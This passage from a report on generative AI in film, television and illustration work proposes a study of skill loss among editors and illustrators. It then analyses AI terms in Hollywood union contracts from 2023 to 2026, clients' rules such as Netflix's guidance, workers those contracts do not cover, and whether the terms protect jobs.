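Meng and colleagues followed the same painters for five years, which is part of what a study of skill loss needs. They recorded how the painters felt about AI and how often they used it, but not how well they could paint without it. The painters' average rating of AI in creative work rose from 1.2 out of 10 in 2022 to 8.1 in 2024, but their opinion of AI could improve that much without their skills declining.

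A better study would recruit editors, animators and illustrators, including people in their first jobs, from studios about to adopt AI. Every six months, participants would spend a paid day working without it. An editor might cut a one-minute advertisement from unfamiliar footage, and an illustrator might draw a new character in three poses. Both would also look for faults the researchers planted in AI-generated material. Experienced professionals would score the work without knowing who had made it or when.

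Between tests, the researchers would record participants' tasks, pay and AI use. They would also pay a random half of the participants to spend half a day a week practising without AI. Several results would be informative:

| Result after three years | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Experienced workers' unaided scores fall, except among those with practice time | Their skills fade through lack of use |
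| Newcomers improve much more with practice time than without it | Ordinary work no longer teaches them enough |
| Scores hold up in both groups, but people spend less time on difficult tasks | The jobs demand less, but workers keep their skills |
| Scores fall equally in both groups | The tests became harder, or the practice was too little to help |

The study would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual spread of scores between workers). Using each person's first score as a baseline could cut that to about 200, if first and later scores had a correlation of 0.7. But Meng and colleagues lost four of their 17 painters over five years. If a quarter of the participants left, the researchers would have to start with about 270 in each group. They would also have to analyse experienced workers and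 newcomers separately, with samples of that size for each. They should keep testing people who leave the industry, whose skills may have suffered most, and would have to pay participants much more than the 40 yuan a year that the painters received.

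## What do contracts and company rules reserve for people?

Union contracts in American film and television now contain many rules about AI, but most govern how a studio uses AI rather than how many people it employs. For example, actors can refuse to let a studio make digital copies of them, while animators can only ask to discuss alternatives to an AI tool. Very few rules require a studio to keep a person in a particular job.

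### Assigning work by contract

A contract can keep a task for a person even if a machine could do it equally well. The Directors Guild of America's *DGA National Board Unanimously Approves Tentative New Agreement* (2026) lists a renewed commitment that members' work "must continue to be performed by a person". A studio that signed the agreement still has to hire a director, however good AI becomes at choosing camera angles. The guild's guide for television directors, *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), uses the phrase "footage is footage" to sum up the rule that the director is in charge whether the images come from a camera or a computer.

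Rules like this depend on a union's bargaining power, so they can weaken in a later negotiation even if the technology hasn't changed. Unions have used several kinds of terms, which leave employers different amounts of freedom:

| Type of term | Example | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Consent and payment | An actor has to agree before a studio makes a digital copy of them | Hire fewer actors, if some agree to copies |
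| Limits on AI-written material | AI doesn't count as a writer | Order fewer scripts or rewrites |
| Notice and consultation | An animator gets written notice before having to use generative AI | Require it anyway |
| Retraining | Studios pay for a programme that teaches directors new skills | Employ fewer people after the training |
| Staffing minimum | A series keeps two writers during production | Cut staff to the minimum |
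| Credit | A studio can't use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit | Hire fewer writers |

### The 2023 and 2024 contracts

Hollywood's writers went back to work in September 2023 after a 148-day strike, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). Under their new contract, AI can't be the author of a script, and AI-generated text doesn't count as source material. Without that rule, a studio could generate a poor first draft and pay a writer the lower rate for a rewrite. Writers can use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't make them use it. The company also has to tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.

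The actors' 2023 contract introduced rules on consent and payment for digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or appearance. A studio also had to notify the union, SAG-AFTRA, and bargain with it before using a "synthetic", an AI-generated character that looks like a real person but isn't a copy of a particular person.

Film crews, including many editors, got weaker terms in 2024. IATSE's *2024-2027 IA Basic Agreement*, their union's contract with the studios, lets producers require employees to use AI. Those who do are still covered by the contract, so a studio can't avoid union wages by calling an editor a "prompt specialist". Employees can ask for a consultation, but only if the production schedule allows time for one. Producers must also protect employees from most legal claims over the AI's output. IATSE's *2024 Summary of Basic Agreement Negotiations*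 adds that a joint committee will develop training in AI skills.

Animation workers won similar rights later that year. Contract wording published by The Animation Guild (2026) requires written notice before an employee has to use generative AI and lets the employee suggest other ways to do the job. The union also won staffing minimums for writers, according to Animation Magazine's *Animation Guild Members Ratify New Contract* (2024). But animators can't refuse to use generative AI or stop studios from training AI on their work, as *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms* reports.

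Some Animation Guild negotiators opposed the contract because they thought it wouldn't prevent job losses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Animation Guild ratifies contract with Hollywood studios despite AI concerns* (2024). The guild's board replied in *The Animation Guild Releases Statement on Contract Ratification* that more than 90 percent of the negotiating team recognised the contract's strength "given our leverage". That is a fairly modest defence, since it suggests the union got what it could rather than what its members needed.

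### What changed in 2026

The actors' contract changed the most. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the new terms, which run from July 2026 to June 2030:

| Situation | Before | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The studio wants a synthetic in a human role | Notify the union and bargain | The synthetic must also bring "significant additional value" |
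| The studio uses a replica to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed on productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| The studio uses a replica that it didn't make itself | Consent needed, with pay open to negotiation | At least a day performer's rate, plus any residuals (payments for reuse) that a live performance would earn |
| The studio makes a replica from ordinary footage, without a scan | The contract didn't mention this explicitly | The same protections as for a scan |

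A studio that wants to use a synthetic, such as an AI-generated shopkeeper, has to show what the character adds beyond what a replica of a real actor would. That value must be to the film or programme, so a lower wage bill probably isn't enough on its own. But the studio could argue that the savings paid for a better battle scene, and the summary doesn't define "significant".

The new contract lets the union seek more than the actor's lost pay when a studio breaks the rule. If the union could recover only that pay, say, $5,000 for a part, a studio would lose little by breaking the rule, even if the union caught it every time.

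More than 90 percent of the actors who voted approved the contract, but only about 19 percent of eligible members voted (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*).

The writers kept their 2023 protections. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* describes one addition, a requirement that companies notify the union if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. Under the guild's *2026 MBA MOA*, this covers only paid licences to unaffiliated companies whose AI is available to the public, so a studio could train its own private model without notifying the union. The union can ask to discuss payment to writers, but the wording, "remuneration, if any", does not guarantee it.

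The directors won similar notice of licences, along with the training programme and control over AI-generated footage. Employers must consult the director before using generative AI in a picture's creative elements. Voice actors in television animation ratified new four-year contracts in October (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) lists expanded AI protections among the gains.

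The crew contract runs until 31 July 2027, and the animators' three-year deal also dates from 2024. Editors and animators are therefore still working under terms their unions negotiated when video generators were much less capable, though AI tools now do part of their work.

### Rules set by clients

Companies that commission work have their own rules. Netflix published guidance on generative AI for its production partners in August 2025. Partners could generally use AI for temporary material, such as mood boards, if they first told their Netflix contact and the tool didn't copy other people's work or train on the production's files. Using AI for finished pictures, main characters or digital replicas of actors could require written approval. The guidance also told partners not to replace performances or union-covered work without consent.

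These rules protect Netflix's copyright and reputation and give the company a chance to stop uses it dislikes. But requiring approval doesn't ban generative AI, and Netflix went on to use it on about 300 titles in 2026.

Artists told Jiang and colleagues that some publishing clients ban AI, and that clients in some other fields forbid it to protect confidential data. A digital artist said most conventions ban AI from their artist alleys, where illustrators sell directly to fans. A scientific illustrator said art directors in any serious field would immediately blacklist someone they caught using AI.

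A ban on AI can protect work more directly than a right to consultation, because a publisher that refuses AI covers has to buy its covers from people. But a client can drop its ban at any time, and enforcement can burden honest artists. One artist in the survey records how most pieces are made to prove that no AI was involved.

### Workers without coverage

A union contract binds only the employers that sign it, which leaves out most visual effects workers. IATSE's first American effects contracts covered people working for Marvel Studios, Walt Disney Pictures and the *Avatar* films. Effects workers at Apple Studios got their first contract, including AI protections, in October 2026 (Lang (2026), in *Apple Studios VFX Workers Secure First IATSE Union Contract*). These contracts are important precedents, but they cover very small groups. When the Apple workers voted to join IATSE, only twelve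 people across six shows voted in favour.

Studios send much of their effects work to outside companies, often abroad, whose artists don't get these protections. The 2024 crew agreement requires employers to tell the union before they subcontract covered work. This gives the union time to object, but the notice requirement alone doesn't stop employers from subcontracting.

Freelancers on platforms such as Upwork have even less protection. They have many clients instead of one employer to bargain with, and American competition law generally prevents independent contractors from setting prices together. Of the visual artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed, 38 percent worked in an industry with organised labour, but only 12 percent belonged to a union or similar organisation.

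Coverage can also vary within one production. SAG-AFTRA's 2025 advertising contracts have detailed rules on consent and pay for AI use, so an actor in an advertisement may have protections that the freelance editor working on it lacks.

Short dramas are another gap. The actors' contract covers those made by major American studios, but pay is negotiable and many of the normal terms don't apply. The union can ask for talks once studios are making these dramas more than experimentally. If the talks fail, it can publish recommendations for actors negotiating individually. Actors will have little protection if American short dramas switch to AI as quickly as China's did.

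### Do the terms protect jobs?

Under the strongest wording for film crews, a producer won't require an employee to provide prompts "in a manner that results in the displacement of any covered employee". In Loeb & Loeb's *How IATSE's AI Protections Are More Evolved Than the Other Guilds* (2024), the firm's entertainment labour lawyer, Ivy Kagan Bierman, interprets this as stopping producers from displacing employees with AI and from making one employee displace another.

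The wording seems narrower than that. Suppose a producer hired six assistant editors for one film, then bought an agent that sorts footage and hired only three for the next. Crews work from production to production, so the producer hasn't dismissed anyone. The union could argue that the three missing jobs count as displacement, but it would need to connect them to prompts the producer required an employee to write. That would be difficult if the agent sorted the footage automatically or an outside company ran it.

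A side letter to the contract also requires producers to negotiate over AI's impact on employees if the union asks. It extends existing protections against technological change to crafts that didn't have them, though producers can still test AI temporarily under working conditions without triggering those protections. Negotiations might lead to severance pay or a slower introduction of AI, but the letter doesn't guarantee that anyone keeps their job.

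Requiring consent and payment for digital replicas can indirectly protect some acting jobs. Studios have less reason to use a replica if it costs as much as hiring the actor for a day, although they may still save on travel, costumes and filming time. Editors and animators have no equivalent right, because a studio can automate their work without copying their faces or voices.

Staffing minimums protect jobs most directly. The writers' contract already required some series to employ two writers besides the showrunner during production. From January 2027, the requirement extends to pay television and expensive streaming series if the writers' room overlaps with production by up to three weeks. If a series used to keep five writers and AI meant it needed only one, the rule would save one job and three would still be lost.

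Contracts can't protect jobs on series that are never made. The Writers Guild says that the industry's contraction has reduced the number of jobs. The guild's 2023 AI protections were in force for much of that time and weren't enough to keep employment steady, but this doesn't show that they failed, because falling streaming budgets and relocation also reduced writers' work.

The contracts also have not kept AI out of production, as we would expect from terms that mostly regulate its use. AFP's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) describes studios forming partnerships with AI start-ups and using the technology more and more openly.

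Compliance is hard to judge from outside. Studios can require confidentiality when they discuss AI plans or training licences with the writers' union. They need a business reason to ask an actor for a scan, but they don't automatically have to disclose that reason. Arbitration rulings would be better evidence, but the actors' new terms have applied only since July 2026. After the writers' vote, the head of their union's eastern branch said the unions would turn to enforcing the contract and monitoring AI.

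### Could strict terms drive work away?

Employers can argue that strict terms would eliminate the union jobs they are meant to protect. If a Los Angeles studio had to employ ten animators on a series that a non-union or foreign company could make with six, a streaming service would have a strong reason to choose the cheaper company.

The writers' new staffing rule applies only to series filming in the US or Canada, so a producer could avoid it by filming in Europe. But two writers' salaries are a small part of an expensive drama's budget, and few producers would move a series just to save that money.

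The current AI terms probably explain little of the relocation so far. Notice and consultation cost a studio very little, and productions were already moving abroad before most of these terms existed. Employers would have a much stronger argument against a large staffing minimum or a right to refuse AI. Those terms would also protect the most jobs, so unions can't dismiss the risk of relocation.

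Unions are trying to make it less attractive to move production elsewhere. The directors won a promise from the studios' most senior executives to lobby for a federal tax incentive for American film and television. The incentive could offset some of the cost of union labour, but unless the law set conditions on employment, a studio could collect it and still use AI to hire fewer people.

Similar rules in other countries would make it harder for studios to avoid AI rules by moving productions abroad. In November 2026, the British performers' union Equity announced what it called the first collective AI protections in UK film and television, according to C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026). Moving a production from Los Angeles to London may therefore do less to help a studio avoid rules on actors' digital replicas, but it would still let the studio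 avoid the American crew contract's AI terms for editors.
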